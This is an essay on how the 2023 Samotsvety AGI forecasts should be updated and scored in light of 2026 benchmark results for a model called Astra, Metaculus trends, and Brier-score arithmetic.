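In a post quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that several reports suggested the Astra model was a genuine advance. His complaint about Huang is fair, because a claim that AGI has arrived can't be checked until someone defines AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether AGI has arrived under Samotsvety's definition, because its games involve no conversation or specialist knowledge. Some of OpenAI's other results suggest that Astra still has gaps. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. OpenAI gives no human scores for either, so this is weak evidence. But nobody has shown that Astra can match a well-informed person with expert help in every area, and it is more likely than not that AGI in the 2023 sense has yet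 to arrive.

### If 2026 ends without AGI

On average, Samotsvety's forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so they would have been much more surprised by its arrival than by its absence.

Non-arrival should still change the later forecasts a little. The pooled chance of AGI by 2030 was 30%. If we imagine 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by 2026 in 10 of them and between then and 2030 in another 20. Once the first 10 are ruled out, 20 of the remaining 90 have AGI by 2030:

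(0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.22.

The same calculation lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 63% to 59%, and by 2100 from 82% to 80%. If we draw straight lines between each forecaster's answers, the median moves from about 2041 to about 2044.

These figures assume that "by" a year means by its end. If the forecasters meant its start, the average chance they gave of AGI by the end of 2026 was about 15%, since that average was rising by about five points a year. The chance of AGI by 2030 would then fall to about 18%.

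A year without AGI is also weak evidence about who was right. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters must have been at least 99% sure that Nick Bostrom wouldn't declare AGI by 2026, compared with Samotsvety's 90%, so the lack of AGI shifts the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.1.

### Evidence in the other direction

The 22% doesn't account for anything the forecasters could have learned about AI since January 2023. Faster progress than they expected should push it back up. To return to 30%, they would need evidence 1.5 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, and to reach 50%, they would need evidence 3.5 times as likely.

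ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about the forecasts. After the benchmark's release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. That title was out of date within months, when Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved a game. But with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

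The other striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. It also says that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. A forecaster who took the "spirit" of AGI to mean original science should give this a lot of weight, but one who pictured a system that can do an office job from start to finish might care more about the 41.4% on AutomationBench.

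This progress counts against the forecasts only to the extent that it was faster than the panel expected. The panel already gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2030, so its members must have expected some impressive systems along the way. They didn't publish what they expected AI to be able to do in 2026, so it's hard to say how far progress has exceeded their expectations.

### How the Metaculus date moved

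The Metaculus forecast gives a rough idea of how a similar group has weighed the two kinds of evidence. In October 2022, its median date for the arrival of general AI was 2039, close to the average of 2041 that Samotsvety gave three months later. 80,000 Hours reports that the median was 2033 by February 2026. A year earlier it was about 2031, so it had recently moved later.

The forecast chance of AGI by 2030 barely changed, from 29% in 2022 to about 31% in February 2026. The second figure is a linear interpolation between the February 2026 forecasts of 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Three years without AGI should have lowered the chance, so the forecasters apparently saw enough progress to offset the lost time and to make AGI in the 2030s look much more likely.

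The question differs from Samotsvety's. One of its four conditions is a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio as well as text, according to the copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki. Another is general robotic skill. 80,000 Hours considers the criteria too strict because robotics lags behind, but also too lax because they don't require long projects or new scientific ideas. The number of forecasters has also grown, from 314 in Epoch AI's 2022 snapshot to nearly 2,000.

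Samotsvety had adapted a Metaculus question about when a machine will pass a long Turing test. The median forecast on that question moved from December 2028 in February 2025 to May 2029 in October 2025, when it had 175 forecasters. On these forecasts, a machine is slightly more likely than not to pass by the end of 2029.

Yet users were far more confident about a similar question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which asked whether a machine would pass the test in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Their forecast in October 2025 was 85%. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap of about 30 points suggests that the exact rules matter a great deal, and Samotsvety did not define its own rules precisely.

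### Scoring the forecasts

To score the forecasts, someone would have to decide whether AGI had arrived "in spirit". Metaculus leaves such decisions to its administrators, but Samotsvety named no judge. The eight forecasters know best what they meant, but they would be judging their own forecasts and might disagree. An outsider would be more neutral but would have to guess at their meaning. The fairest arrangement would be for each forecaster to write down now which abilities would count, and for someone else to apply those standards in 2030.

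Assuming everyone accepts the ruling, the pooled 30% forecast would get a Brier score of (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.30² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. The panel would therefore score worse than that in the first case and much better in the second, even though its forecast and reasoning would be the same in both.

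A good score wouldn't prove much either. If AGI doesn't arrive, a rival who said 3% would score 0.001 and beat the panel. But if the right probability was 30%, that overconfident rival still had a 70% chance of scoring better. The 10% forecast for 2026 has the same problem, because it will score an excellent 0.01 if the year ends without AGI, while someone who thought AGI impossible will score a perfect zero.

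The later deadlines add less information than they seem to. If AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2050 and 2100, so one event settles all three forecasts. If it doesn't, the next deadline is 20 years later.

The individual scores for 2030 would depend just as heavily on whether AGI arrived. If it did, F6, who gave the highest chance (40%), would have the best score on the panel, 0.36, and F8, who gave the lowest (20%), would have the worst, 0.64. If it didn't, F8 would have the best score, 0.04, and F6 the worst, 0.16.
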